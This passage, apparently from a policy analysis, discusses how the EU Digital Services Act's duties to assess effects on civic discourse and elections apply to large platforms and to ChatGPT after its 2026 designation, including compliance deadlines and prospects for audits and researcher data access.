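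The European Union's Digital Services Act has the widest scope. Its chapter *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* requires very large platforms and search engines to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". That wording doesn't limit the effects to users. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) also recognize that these services have become important in shaping public opinion and voting.

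On 31 August 2026, the European Commission applied these duties to ChatGPT by classifying it as a very large search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the decision to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service.

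Experience with other services gives little reason to expect detailed spillover estimates soon. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found little substantive progress in the risk reports that platforms published in November 2025. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat biased editing as a systemic risk without evidence that it affects civic discourse or voting. An audit that surveyed non-users could help provide that evidence. The Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to platform data for studying systemic risks, so outsiders could do part of the work.
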